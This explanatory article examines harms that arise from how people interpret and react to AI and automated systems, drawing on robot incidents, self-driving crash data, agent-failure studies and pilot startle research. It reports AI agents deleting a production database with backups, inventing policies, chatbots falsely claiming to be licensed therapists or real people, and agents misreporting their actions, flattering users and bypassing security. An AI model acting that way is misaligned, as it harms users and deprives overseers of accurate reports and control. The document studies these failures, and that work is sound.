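# Harms that arise from how people read and react to an AI's behaviour

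## What it means for a human response to cause the harm

Human-response harm is harm that follows from an AI's behaviour mainly because of how a person interpreted it or reacted to it. Such harm can occur when a driver stops watching the road because the car has steered well for months, or when a reader repeats a citation that a chatbot invented. The subject has its roots in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, which dealt with autopilots and control rooms long before chatbots became a concern. It now extends to AI agents, which are physical or software systems that take actions towards a goal with some independence.

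A small case from Macau shows most elements of this kind of harm. At about nine in the evening on 5 March 2026, a woman in her seventies stopped on a narrow walkway to look at her phone, and a humanoid robot stopped behind her. She turned, saw it and was frightened. "You're making my heart race!" she shouted, according to CBS News' *Woman hospitalized after being startled by humanoid robot* (2026). The robot never touched her and she had no injury, but she felt ill and needed hospital treatment, police told the news agency Lusa (*Macau*, 2026). She pressed no charges. Mok reported in *Robot ‘arrested’ after elderly woman startled and sent to hospital in Macau* that video of two officers escorting the robot away led social media users to joke about an arrest. But the police returned the robot to its operator and told him to be careful.

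The operator worked for a tutoring centre and was testing the robot for use in promotions. According to the centre's account in Macau Daily Times' *Lawmakers seek tighter safety rules after humanoid robot startles pedestrian*, the robot had obstacle avoidance and ran on a mixture of programmed movement and remote control, with staff supervising. AI may therefore have played no part in the episode, and a remote-controlled toy of the same size might have frightened her just as badly. In November 2026, a lifelike robot in a white medical uniform caused a similar fright at Jiangsu Province Hospital in Nanjing while standing still, head bowed, opposite an escalator. The hospital removed it the day after a complaint, according to 席 (2026), in *“把人吓飞”的仿真机器人进医院，合适吗*, a newspaper commentary on whether such robots belong in hospitals.

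In the Macau case, the robot apparently worked as intended, and a woman still ended up in hospital. Asianet Newsable reports that the robot had paused to let her move aside, while she believed it was following her. Obstacle avoidance is meant to stop a robot short of a pedestrian, so a safety test that counted only collisions would have rated the encounter a success. Two legislators later called for stricter rules and warned of system failures, algorithmic anomalies and operating errors, but no account of that evening describes a malfunction. *Humanoid Robot Injures Child During Dance Performance in Shaanxi* (OECD, 2026) summarises a different kind of case, in which a dancing robot's arm hit a child in the face at a mall. The blow itself caused that harm, however the child interpreted it. Cases like the one in Macau are more of a concern when robots are autonomous, because a human operator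 can at least notice that stopping close behind a stranger at night is a bad idea, while software can detect this only if someone has built it to.

### The causal chain

Laid out in order, a human-response harm has five links:

1. The system acts, or fails to act.
2. A person perceives this, or misses it.
3. The person interprets it: what the system is doing, why, and what it will do next.
4. The person responds. Doing nothing counts as a response.
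5. Harm follows, to that person or to somebody else.

Doing nothing can also be a response that causes harm. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See, describes how the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*'s automated navigation system malfunctioned. The crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

Different mechanisms act at different links in the chain. Startle goes almost straight from perception to response, because the body reacts to a sudden stimulus before the person has worked out what it is. Automation surprise arises at interpretation, when the system does something its user didn't expect or fails to do something they did. A wrong inference of intent also arises at interpretation, but here the person sees the action clearly and mistakes its purpose, as the woman in Macau did if she thought the robot was following her. Overtrust takes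 effect before the action happens, because someone who expects no failure stops looking and may not perceive the action at all. A workaround arises at the response, when a user who may understand the system perfectly well bypasses a safeguard because it gets in the way of the work.

### A replacement test

A thought experiment helps to decide whether an incident belongs to the class. We imagine that the AI acted in the same way, but that an informed and attentive person in the same position responded to it instead. The incident passes the test if the harm would not have happened.

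Macau passes. Somebody who had seen the robot coming and knew what it was would have stepped aside, possibly irritated. Shaanxi fails.

The test's result depends on how informed and attentive the substitute is. "Informed" must mean knowing what sort of system this is, what it is for and how it tends to fail. It cannot include knowing that this particular output is false, because a person who already knows the truth is never misled, and the test would then attribute nearly every deception to the human. "Attentive" must mean as attentive as a rested person can stay for the whole task. A stricter standard attributes more incidents to the human, so anyone who applies the test should say which standard they used.

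It also matters which response one replaces. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, sorted 695 publicly documented incidents into twelve kinds of breakdown between people and AI agents. In one of them a coding agent deleted a company's production database, with its backups, in roughly nine seconds. No onlooker could have stepped in, so at that moment the incident fails the test. Go back to the point at which the agent got access to both the database and the backups, and an informed person might have refused. (Wang and colleagues count any breakdown in the interaction that hurts the people using or encountering an agent, which is a much wider category than human-response harm.)

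The same collection includes harder cases. The support agent of Cursor, a coding tool, answered customers under the name "Sam" and explained a login bug as the normal effect of a single-device policy that did not exist. Customers took the reply as an official statement, complained in public and, by some reports, cancelled their subscriptions. An informed customer could know that language models invent things and still have nowhere better to check, since the support desk is where customers ask about policy. The harm would therefore remain with an informed customer as the substitute, and the false statement is its main cause. The verdict is the opposite for the *Guardian* articles that ChatGPT invented and credited to real reporters, because a search of the newspaper's archive would have exposed them. Many false answers fall between these two cases because they can be checked, but checking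 takes more effort than the answer is worth. The verdict on those depends on how much checking one expects of the substitute.

Deliberate misuse creates a different problem for the test. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026), which compares AI incidents with companies' risk disclosures, gives the example of deepfake scam advertisements on Facebook. Making the swindler better informed or more attentive would not help the victims, since he may already understand the tool very well. Changing the *victim's* response, though, might prevent the loss, so the test's result depends on whose response is replaced. The sensible fix is to ask about intent first. Network Rail's *A Guide to using the Fair Culture Flowchart* (2013), written for managers on Britain's railways who review what a member of staff did, puts a deliberate-harm test before its other three tests. Using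 the same filter here excludes the scam from human-response harms. It still includes harm caused when a nurse silences a nagging alarm to get through the shift, because she deliberately departed from procedure but did not intend the harm.

Persuasion meant to mislead is the most awkward of the borderline cases. Chatbots on Meta's AI Studio claimed to be licensed therapists and made up licence numbers. Another chatbot told a 76-year-old man with cognitive impairment "I'm REAL" and gave him an address at which to meet; he died while trying to get there. Both cases formally pass the test, since an informed and attentive person would have believed neither claim. But the test assumes that people could have responded differently to the same action, and the more successful the persuasion, the fewer people do. This man could hardly have responded as an informed and attentive person would. If a designer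 or user set out to deceive, the intent filter removes the case. If nobody did, and the false claims came from the system's training, the case remains mixed, because the harm went through the man's interpretation but the chatbot's statement was of a kind that invites that interpretation.

### How much is "mainly"?

A yes-or-no test suits single events. For risks, the same idea gives a fraction:

share due to the response = 1 − P(harm | *a*, *r\**) / P(harm | *a*, *r*)

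Suppose that a driver-assistance system overlooks a stopped lorry, and that this leads to a crash for eight in a hundred ordinary drivers but only two in a hundred informed and attentive ones. The share of crashes attributable to the drivers' response is then 1 − 2/8, or 75 per cent. Now suppose the drivers stay the same but a better system overlooks only a tenth as many stopped lorries. That would prevent 90 per cent of the crashes. The two shares add up to more than 100 per cent because either change would have prevented many of the same crashes. These numbers are invented, but real shares can overlap in the same way. "Mainly" therefore cannot mean the largest part of a total divided between the causes.

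The role of the response also differs between cases. In Macau it produced the harm, because nothing would have happened if the woman had never turned round. On the *Royal Majesty* the navigation system had already failed, and the human response was a missing safeguard. The Macau case is therefore easy to call a human-response harm, but people could dispute that label for the *Royal Majesty*.

Anyone who counts such harms has to draw a line somewhere on this continuum, and the total depends on where they draw it. Allmendinger and colleagues labelled each incident by where the harm arose. Of 1,901 incidents, they attributed 1,107 to the system's capability, 472 to its interaction with people and 315 to effects on society. The 472, about a quarter, are not an estimate of human-response harm, because the interaction category includes manipulation and misuse, which the intent filter would largely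 remove. They also put 730 of the 796 incidents classed as system failures under capability. That group includes false or misleading information, although a false answer usually does damage only after somebody has believed it.

Passing the replacement test does not settle who is to blame. The woman's fright was a necessary cause of her trip to hospital, but nobody would say that she was at fault, and the police spoke to the operator. Accident investigators who want to judge an individual use the substitution test, which asks whether an ordinary colleague with similar training would have acted differently in the same place. If not, blaming the individual explains little and hides what is wrong with the system. The two tests can give different results. If an ideal user would have avoided the harm but most real users would have responded as this one did, the response caused the harm and the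 design should still be examined. The FDA already takes this approach to medical devices in the United States. In its usability guidance, it asks manufacturers to reduce use errors and the resulting harm through the design of the device. No causal test can determine who ought to bear the cost of such a redesign.

### Trust, reliance and the misuse of automation

Trust and reliance are different links in the chain, though everyday speech treats the words as near-synonyms. Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is a behaviour, acting on a system's output or leaving a task to it. Lee and See borrow a sequence from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions turn into behaviour if circumstances permit.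 Circumstances often prevent that last step. An operator who trusts an automated controller may have no time to engage it, or may find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves. People may also rely on a system they don't trust. A clerk with two hundred files and an hour left may accept a program's decisions while thinking poorly of them. A survey that finds low trust in a system is therefore weak evidence that people are careful with it.

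Calibrated trust is trust that matches how reliable the system is in the situation at hand. Lee and See define overtrust as trust that exceeds the system's capabilities, and distrust as trust that falls short of them. The definition of calibrated trust should also include the stakes, since a person can judge the chance of failure correctly and still underestimate the loss. Lee and See add two finer measures, resolution and specificity. Resolution is how closely trust follows differences in capability. When it is poor, a large drop in capability barely changes the user's trust. Specificity is whether trust applies to a particular function or mode, or to the machine as a whole. A driver might be right about how reliable lane-keeping is on average but badly wrong about it in heavy rain.

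The standard vocabulary for the behaviour itself comes from Parasuraman and Riley, who in 1997 distinguished use, misuse, disuse and abuse of automation. Use means that operators voluntarily switch automation on or off. Misuse is overreliance, which leads to lapses in monitoring and biased decisions. Their term does not imply bad intent, as "misuse" usually does in current writing on AI.

Disuse means not using automation that would have helped. Lee and See mention paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the benefit. A common cause, according to Parasuraman and Riley, is false alarms, which become more common when designers ignore how rare the fault is. Suppose a fault is present in one check out of a thousand, and an alarm catches every fault but also sounds in one per cent of the healthy checks. About ten in every eleven alarms are then false.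 An operator who learns from experience to ignore them is being reasonable, but will ignore the real alarm as well.

Abuse occurs when designers and managers automate a function without due regard for how this affects the performance of the people around it, leaving the operator with whatever tasks remain. Parasuraman and Riley argue that abuse can promote both misuse and disuse, which is a good reason to look beyond the last person involved when explaining a harm. Wang and colleagues describe what looks like a present-day instance. People who deploy AI agents often have to choose between letting the agent run to the end of the task and approving every step, with few controls in between. Either choice shapes the user's response in advance.

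Both frameworks were developed for machines with bounded tasks and outputs that can be scored. *The User-In-Context Framework* (Fabes, Martin and Costanzo, 2026) argues that such frameworks capture only part of how people respond to chatbots. The paper is conceptual, not experimental, but its point about memory raises a serious problem for the replacement test. A chatbot that learns from its user changes over time, so by the five-hundredth conversation the person is responding to a system that their own earlier responses helped to make. The test can hold the AI's action fixed for a single exchange, but over months, different early responses would have led to different later actions, so it can no longer vary one without the other.

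## How to tell from crash and incident records whether people's responses were the cause

Applying the replacement test to a real accident requires knowing what the person saw, what they took it to mean and what they did. Accident records rarely contain any of this. They list vehicles, damage and injuries, and at best include a short account by one of the parties. Researchers therefore usually start by comparing totals to see whether people run into automated machines more often than into ordinary ones.

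The best-documented case is the self-driving car hit from behind, because California requires companies that test such cars to report every crash, however slight, and the miles driven. A driver who expects the car in front to roll through a junction, and hits it when it stops, has misread its behaviour, so the crash is a human-response harm. But a driver looking at a phone would have hit any car. That crash also passes the replacement test, since an attentive driver would have braked, even though the AI made no difference. So one also has to ask whether the crash would have happened with an ordinary car in front. Nobody can answer that for a single collision, but comparing crash rates is an attempt to answer it for many at once.

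### The excess in California

Goodall (2021), in *Comparison of Automated Vehicle Struck-from-Behind Crash Rates with National Rates*, reviewed 256 crash reports that companies filed in California between October 2014 and March 2020. In 73 per cent of the crashes in automated mode, another vehicle struck the automated car from behind. There were 122 such collisions, or 17.2 per million miles.

The rate for human drivers came from a study that put cameras and motion sensors in the cars of more than 3,500 drivers, so it included small bumps that nobody would report to the police. The study had recruited too many young and old drivers, so the rate was adjusted for age, which gave 3.6 per million miles. In 18 of the automated cars' 122 collisions, the safety driver had taken over just before the impact. Leaving those out lowers the automated cars' rate only to 14.5 per million miles.

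Much of the gap reflects where the cars drove. Companies tested in city traffic and along commercial streets, while the 3,500 drivers drove on all kinds of roads, including country roads and motorways. The human rate was 7.6 on business and industrial streets and 6.6 in urban areas. Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving project, tested mostly around suburban Mountain View and had a rate of 10.4. Its 95 per cent confidence interval (7.5 to 14.0) overlaps the one for human drivers on business streets (6.1 to 9.4), so the difference could be due to chance.

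Cruise, then a subsidiary of General Motors, tested in downtown San Francisco and had a rate of 43.6. This is far above the human urban rate, but that rate is based on about five crashes, and Goodall doubts that the streets it covers were as busy as those in downtown San Francisco.

### Sudden braking or unexpected stops

If sudden braking were the main cause, the excess collisions should mostly involve cars that were still moving when they were hit. For all companies together, Goodall found nearly the same rate whether the automated car was moving (8.4 collisions per million miles) or stopped (8.9). Human drivers on urban and business streets were hit at similar rates while moving (6.9 and 6.5), but much less often while stopped (0.0 and 1.8). Goodall concludes that if the automated cars' behaviour contributes at all, the reason is more likely to be when and where they stop than how hard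 they brake. Automated cars stop completely at stop signs and before turning right on a red light, as the law requires, but many human drivers do not. Goodall could not test this explanation because the human data had no baseline for those manoeuvres.

This conclusion needs caution for two reasons. First, a car that brakes hard and comes to rest a second before the impact may be recorded as stopped, so the category does not exclude sudden braking. Second, the combined figure hides a large difference between the two main fleets. Waymo's cars were stopped in 37 of 47 collisions, but Cruise's were stopped in only 20 of 67. Dividing these counts by the miles that the published rates imply gives Waymo about 8.2 collisions per million miles while stopped and 2.2 while moving, and Cruise about 13 while stopped and 31 while moving. Waymo's moving rate is well below that of human drivers on business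 streets, so its whole excess came from collisions while its cars were stopped. Sudden braking remains a plausible cause for Cruise, even though the combined data seem to be evidence against it.

The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, later found evidence of this. Its investigators obtained data on 7,632 occasions when Cruise's software braked hard, whether rightly or wrongly. According to NHTSA's *Automated Driving System (ADS)* (2024), the report that closed the investigation, Cruise vehicles had contributed to ten crashes, four of which injured a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. NHTSA's recall papers mention three early reports in which the car braked hard because somebody was approaching fast from behind, when braking is especially likely to cause a collision.

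NHTSA's *Rear-end Collisions Involving Zoox Vehicles* (2025) closed a similar investigation, which linked hard braking by the robotaxi company Zoox's cars to four collisions, three of them with injuries. Both companies changed their software. More cautious road users might have avoided some of these crashes, but the systems were primarily at fault. Data on the cars' own braking, which crash totals do not include, revealed the faults.

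In more recent federal records, rear-end collisions again involved a stopped lead car more often than a slowing one. Wiacek (2026), in *Characterization of ADS Performance by Pre-Crash Movement and Crash Type*, an NHTSA analysis of 1,493 crashes between July 2021 and June 2025, found that the automated car was in front in 97 per cent of rear-end collisions. When it had no safety driver and the automation was engaged, it was stopped in 78 per cent of them, moving at a steady lower speed in 13 per cent and slowing down in 9 per cent. *Characteristics Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Pre-crash Scenarios* (2025) covers a smaller set of 322 crashes, of which 32.6 per cent were rear-end collisions with a stopped lead vehicle and 10.9 per cent were rear-end collisions with one that was slowing down. These figures are shares of crashes, and without mileage data they cannot show whether ordinary cars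 do any better at the same junctions.

### A lower rate for driverless Waymos

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), found that other vehicles rear-ended driverless Waymos 40 per cent less often per mile than they rear-ended human drivers. This does not contradict the earlier study's opposite headline, because the two studies measured different things.

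| | Goodall | Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Cars | All companies testing in California, chiefly Cruise and Waymo | Waymo only, with nobody driving |
| Period | October 2014 to March 2020 | July 2021 to December 2024 |
| What counts as a crash | Damage of any amount, or injury | A crash that a reasonable person would report to the police |
| Human comparison | Cars with cameras and sensors, all road types | Police-reported crashes in the same urban areas, without freeways |
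| Struck from behind per million miles, automated | 17.2 | 0.26 |
| Struck from behind per million miles, human | 3.6 | 0.43 |

The last row shows how much the definition matters. The human rate for such collisions is eight times lower in the later study because it counted far fewer of people's crashes, not because drivers improved that much within a few years. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that people leave around half of all crashes unreported.

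To make the companies' reports comparable, Teoh and colleagues reduced 1,692 records to 736 separate crashes on public roads with the automation engaged. They then read the narratives and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police, disregarding the expensive sensors and the company names on the doors. They concluded that a reasonable person would have called in only 22 per cent of the crashes, and in 14 per cent of those in which the automated car was standing still.

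That filter is fair for a comparison with police data, but it removes most of the low-speed collisions at junctions that made up the Californian excess. Waymos could in principle still have more minor collisions than human drivers and fewer serious ones.

A rough calculation suggests that part of the fall is still real. About a fifth of all front-to-rear crashes in the federal reports passed the filter. If that share also holds for driverless Waymos, the 13 rear-end collisions behind the headline figure would represent about 65 of any severity, or 1.3 per million miles, compared with 10.4 for Waymo in California up to 2020. Better software or different streets could explain the drop. The estimate is crude because the one-fifth share is an average over all companies.

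There were only thirteen crashes, so although Waymo's rate was 0.60 times the human rate, the confidence interval ran from 0.35 to 1.03, which just includes no difference. The study shows no sign of an excess among collisions worth reporting. The evidence that Waymos crash less overall is much stronger. They had 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 for human drivers, or 68 per cent fewer.

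### Why the share can rise while the rate falls

A high share of rear-end collisions looks suspicious, and news stories often present it that way. In an invented example, human drivers on some set of roads have 10 crashes per million miles, and in 3 of these somebody hits them from behind. An automated car on the same roads has 2.8 crashes per million miles, and in 1.8 of these somebody hits it from behind.

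| Crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Automated car |
|---|---|---|
| Struck from behind | 3 | 1.8 |
| All other crashes | 7 | 1 |
| Total | 10 | 2.8 |
| Share struck from behind | 30% | 64% |

The rate of rear-end collisions has fallen by 40 per cent, but their share of all crashes has more than doubled. The share rose because the automated car has become very good at avoiding the crashes it would have caused itself, not because it confuses the drivers behind it.

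The same pattern appears in real data. In Teoh and colleagues' counts, 13 of 64 Waymo crashes (20 per cent) were two-vehicle collisions in which the Waymo was struck from behind, compared with 11 per cent for human drivers. Waymos were struck from behind more than six times as often as they hit the car in front, which happened only 0.04 times per million miles. Among human drivers the two rates are equal, since every such collision involves one driver who strikes and one who is struck. The 73 per cent figure from California is therefore not evidence of misleading behaviour without the rate.

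### What the individual crashes add

Reading crashes one at a time can bring out causes that the totals hide. For Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026), a journalist went through 78 crashes of driverless Waymos between August 2025 and March 2026, all serious enough to cause an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind:

- 24 while it was stopped at a stop sign or traffic light
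- 13 while it was moving
- 6 while it was giving way to a pedestrian or another vehicle
- 4 after it had stopped to pick up or drop off a passenger
- 1 when a speeding car hit a queue of stopped cars that included it

In most of these crashes, the Waymo was where any car might have been, and the other driver's mistake would have done as much harm behind an ordinary car. The 24 crashes at signs and lights leave some doubt, because the count does not separate stop signs from red lights. Drivers expect a car to wait at a red light, but a driver who is used to rolling through stop signs may not expect a car to stop fully at one.

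Only a few crashes involve a stop that may have misled somebody. In one, a Waymo stopped because it detected a possible emergency vehicle, though there may not have been one. In another, the car began to move, then stopped and put on its hazard lights, and Waymo did not explain why. A third car braked for a dog in Phoenix, perhaps abruptly, and the vehicle behind ran into it. At least one other was standing in a no-stopping zone in San Francisco.

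The most dramatic case would not appear in any count of rear-end collisions, because no vehicle hit the Waymo. A routing error had sent it onto a freeway it was not cleared to use, and on a rainy morning it stopped in the right-hand lane just past an entrance ramp. Four vehicles got round it over the next two minutes. The fifth driver tried to do the same and collided with a pickup truck, which went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Two passengers complained of back pain. Four drivers had got past, which suggests that the fifth driver's response mattered. But an informed person would still blame the stop first, because the car should not have been on the freeway.

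These narratives come from Waymo, which has an interest in how they read, and they don't include the drivers behind explaining what they expected. The numbers also can't be compared directly with those in other studies. Understanding AI estimates that Waymos drove at least 100 million miles in the period, so 48 collisions from behind could mean nearly 0.5 per million miles. That is almost twice the IIHS figure, even though these are supposed to be the serious cases. One likely reason is that a complaint of pain can be enough for an injury report, while the IIHS researchers tended to discount such complaints if the person had left the scene.

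### Records of agent failures

Software agents have no equivalent of the mileage report. Two large studies from 2026 try to map how agents fail the people around them. Wang and colleagues took their 695 incidents from two public collections that rely largely on media reports. Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, started from 163,487 posts about AI agents in eight communities on the discussion site Reddit, and then surveyed 73 experienced users. They looked for cases where an agent carried out a delegated task in a way its user had not expected, and left out cases where the agent simply could not do the task.

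Both studies classify what went wrong rather than what caused the harm, so the table sorts their categories by cause. The figures in brackets show how many incidents Wang and colleagues assigned each mode to.

| | Wang and colleagues, 12 failure modes | Mittal and colleagues, 23 categories |
|---|---|---|
| Harm mainly through what the user believes or comes to depend on | Unclear agent role (88), unclear provenance (224), emotional and cognitive dependency (54) | False accounts of the agent's actions, environment, tools or sources; overconfidence; giving in to the user against the evidence; flattery; too generous self-assessment |
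| Depends on what the user could have noticed or refused | Undetected failure (152), limited visibility (38), overextended authority (44) | Passing a check while missing its point; asking permission too often; unsuitable plans |
| Mainly a system fault | Boundary violation (261), insufficient control (81), no timely intervention (60), failed intervention or handoff (42), no effective repair (42), behavioural drift (56) | Ignoring instructions, the approved plan or changed circumstances; running on without progress; wasting resources; stopping early; exceeding the task or role; not asking before consequential actions; bypassing security; over-empowering sub-agents; exposing information |

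The top row matters most here. It includes cases where an agent reports having updated a file when it hasn't, and its user carries on as if it had. In the bottom row, better-informed users would often have made no difference. For example, an agent that ignores a command to stop is faulty however attentive its user is.

The middle row is the hardest to judge because, as with false answers, the verdict depends on how much checking one expects of the user. The label "undetected failure" covers both errors that a reasonable check would have caught and errors that were invisible. Individual incidents may also not fit the row their category is in. The counts for the 12 modes add up to 1,142 because one incident can have several modes, so a row's total is not a share of the 695 incidents.

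All 12 modes occur at both low autonomy, where the user takes part in each contribution, and high autonomy, where the agent acts alone between check-ins. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that lowering an agent's autonomy changes the form of a failure but does not remove it. They may be right, but the finding partly reflects how they built the categories. They acknowledge that 65 per cent of the incidents they drew the categories from were low-autonomy, and they kept the categories broad enough to cover both levels. Some modes occur mostly at one level. Of the 60 incidents with no timely intervention, 54 were at high autonomy, whereas 49 of the 54 dependency cases were at low autonomy.

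Neither study shows how common any of these failures is, because that requires a denominator, such as the number of tasks people give to agents, and no public record has one. The collections behind the 695 incidents over-represent severe outcomes, consumer products and stories in English. The search also missed some incidents in those collections. Wang and colleagues checked a sample of 280 entries that their search had not selected and found that 23 qualified, which would mean roughly 230 further incidents in the whole set.

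The Reddit figures have a similar problem. A program found 4,367 posts with at least one failure, under 3 per cent of the total, but people post about what annoys or amazes them, and most of the communities were about programming or running one's own models. Mittal and colleagues say they used the posts to find kinds of failure, not to estimate how often they happen.

They used the survey to estimate frequency and call the result prevalence. It is the share of people rating each category (14 to 17 per category) who had ever experienced that failure, so someone who experienced it once counts the same as someone who experiences it daily. By this measure, the most common failure was giving in to the user against the evidence, which 15 of 17 had experienced. The correlation between this ranking and the one from Reddit is only 0.03.

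People's recall was no more reliable. Only 36 of the 73 described a specific delegation failure when asked at the start for an example of their own. Nobody mentioned flattery, although 13 of the 16 people who later rated it said they had experienced it. Any incident collection that relies on voluntary reports will have similar gaps.

Records probably miss the most harmful failures most often. Across the 23 categories, participants expected the failures they judged more serious to be harder to notice (a correlation of −0.61). These are opinions about written scenarios, and nobody measured whether users would have noticed the failures. Participants may also have rated some failures as serious because they seemed hard to notice. But if their judgement is even roughly right, records based on users' reports contain too many harmless irritations and too few serious failures, including cases where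 somebody believed a false report and never checked it.

More reports alone would not fix this, because the entries lack the details needed to judge the part people played. According to Wang and colleagues, neither collection records how much autonomy the agent had, how many actions it took after the last human input, whether it had to stop for approval, or whether anyone could undo the result. Without these facts, it is often impossible to tell whether an attentive person had any chance to prevent the harm.

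## Startle and sudden evasive reactions

Much of the evidence on sudden reactions to machines comes from flight simulators because experiments, unlike accident records, can show what a person expected just before things went wrong. In a simulator, researchers can present the same emergency to pilots who expect it and to pilots who don't.

This research separates startle, the body's involuntary reaction to a sudden stimulus, from surprise, a slower reaction to something that differs from what a person expected. Each can occur without the other. Lightning startles a pilot flying through a forecast thunderstorm but hardly surprises them, while a display that silently goes blank may surprise the pilot without startling them.

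Landman (2019), a doctoral thesis on airline pilots, puts the first measurable signs of startle at 10 to 20 milliseconds after the stimulus. The person blinks, their neck muscles contract and they stop what they were doing. They then check whether the threat is real. If it isn't, the arousal fades. If it is, stress builds and their attention shifts from plans and goals to whatever is most conspicuous. In the 1960s and 1970s, Thackray found that a startling stimulus disrupted, for at least 30 seconds, pilots' ability to track a target.

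Surprise impairs action differently. In Landman and colleagues' 2017 model, people understand a situation through a "frame", a body of knowledge about what is going on, what will happen next and what to do about it. An observation that doesn't fit the frame causes surprise, and the person has to adjust the frame or find another before they can act sensibly. This takes effort and working memory, which stress also uses up. Someone who is both startled and surprised therefore has less capacity to work out what is happening when they most need it. Until they find a frame that fits, the old one can distort how they interpret even correct information. When Landman misled volunteers about how far their aircraft was banking, some misread an accurate instrument and steered the wrong way.

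Pilots report surprise far more often than startle. *A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle, and surprise effects in the aviation context* cites 902 reports of surprise and 134 of startle in a US incident database between 1994 and 2013. The ratio is only a rough guide, because pilots often use the two words interchangeably.

### An unexpected stall in the simulator

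Landman, Groen and colleagues (2017), in *The Influence of Surprise on Upset Recovery Performance in Airline Pilots*, tested the model on 20 airline pilots with an average of about 7,000 flying hours. The emergency was a stall, in which the wings lose lift because they meet the air at too steep an angle. Pilots recover by pushing the nose down. The participants were briefed on this procedure and practised on eight upsets. Each then faced the same stall twice, once expecting it and once not. The order was reversed for half the group.

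For the expected stall, the pilots knew something would stall the aircraft as they crossed a landmark. Before the unexpected stall, the experimenters led them to believe a new part of the session, about sensory illusions, had begun. They also asked each pilot to rate their motion sickness on a scale down by the throttle, so the pilot was looking away when a tailwind cut the airspeed by 75 knots in five seconds.

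| Part of the recovery procedure | Pilots who did it, stall expected | Pilots who did it, stall unexpected |
|---|---|---|
| Switched off the automatic throttle early | 11 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Began by pushing the nose down | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| Reacted promptly to the stall warning and avoided another | 10 of 20 | 5 of 20 |
| Used the trim to help | 9 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

Fourteen pilots followed fewer steps of the stall recovery procedure when the stall was unexpected than when they expected it, and no pilot followed more. The pilots took 4.1 seconds to react to the unexpected stall instead of 2.0, although some of that delay must have come from looking away. All of them recovered safely, and the average loss of altitude rose only from about 1,500 to 1,700 feet. Several pilots missed steps even when they expected the stall, so they hadn't fully mastered the procedure. Landman and colleagues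 accept that better-trained pilots might have been less affected by the surprise.

The pilots' ratings suggest that surprise caused most of the effect. On a scale from 0 to 10, surprise rose from 1.4 to 8.4 and startle from 1.2 to 4.3, while anxiety and heart rate barely differed. But startle also rose, so surprise may not account for the whole effect.

A newer experiment suggests the opposite. In *Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance*, Chen, Landman and colleagues (2026) had 26 pilots fly eight short scenarios, including an engine failure, a shift of heavy cargo and a lightning strike. The pilots also listened to numbers and clicked a button once for odd ones and twice for even ones. They answered 49 milliseconds later for each extra point on a five-point startle scale, while surprise had no separate effect.

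The two results are compatible. Clicking for odd and even numbers shows how much attention a pilot has to spare, but not whether they have understood the emergency, which is where surprise should matter. Chen and colleagues suggest that their events may have been too simple to require much rethinking. The startle effect was also small. Going from the bottom of the scale to the top would add about 0.2 seconds, less than the engine failure alone added.

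How long the slowdown lasted depended on what the pilot had to do next. It faded quickly after the lightning strike and after a display failure, neither of which required any action. When pilots had to fight for control of the aircraft, it lasted throughout the 28 seconds that Chen and colleagues measured. Real emergencies probably have stronger effects, since pilots in a simulator know they are safe and that something is likely to happen.

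### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Airbus A330 on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The accident did much to make startle a concern of aviation regulators. The captain was on a rest break and two co-pilots were at the controls. Ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and because the readings no longer agreed, the autopilot disconnected and the flight controls switched to a mode with fewer protections. French investigators reconstructed what followed in BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012). Counted from the disconnection, the main events were:

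- **0 seconds:** An alarm announced the disconnection. The aircraft rolled by 8.4 degrees within two seconds, before either pilot had moved the controls.
- **Next few seconds:** One co-pilot took over, made large corrections to the roll and pulled the nose up abruptly.
- **About 4 seconds:** A stall warning sounded briefly. The other co-pilot asked, "What is that?"
- **About 10 seconds:** Both remarked that they had lost the speed readings, but neither called for the procedure for unreliable airspeed.
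- **46 seconds:** After a steep climb, the stall warning started again. It sounded for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it.
- **About 90 seconds:** The captain returned. The aircraft was already in a stall, and it stayed in one until it hit the sea, 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection.

BEA attributes the excessive first pull on the controls to startle and emotional shock. It adds that the co-pilots had no practice flying by hand at high altitude and that the controls were responding in an unfamiliar way. The pilot had also been uneasy about the weather ahead for some time, which probably made the shock worse.

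Startle doesn't explain why he *kept* pulling, and the BEA lists several possible reasons without choosing between them. He may have been absorbed by the roll or by the messages on the screen, or have been half-consciously carrying out a climb he had wanted to make earlier. He may also have been drawn to the clear sky just above the clouds, or have had no mental capacity left for handling the aircraft.

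The information shown to the crew made the problem harder to diagnose. They received no message that the speed measurements disagreed. The screen showed a maximum speed but no minimum, which could lead a pilot to think that flying too fast was the main danger and to raise the nose. Guidance bars on the display disappeared and came back, and just before the second stall warning they indicated a slight nose-up input. The crew's training session on unreliable airspeed had included none of the messages that now appeared on the screen.

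Startle may therefore explain the first few seconds, while the failure to find a new frame better explains the minutes that followed. This fits Landman's model, but the evidence comes only from recordings, and nobody survived to describe what they had been thinking.

The crash passes the replacement test, since a crew that recognised the fault and held a steady attitude and thrust could have kept flying. The left-hand speed display was wrong for only 29 seconds, and the right-hand one for 61 at most. But crews in earlier incidents of this kind had also struggled. Nearly all of those who heard the stall warning thought it irrelevant, and none carried out the emergency manoeuvre for unreliable airspeed. That is a strong reason to examine the design and the training before blaming these two pilots. The autopilot was conventional automation, but any system that hands back control without warning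 can put its user in the same position.

### People who move out of a robot's way

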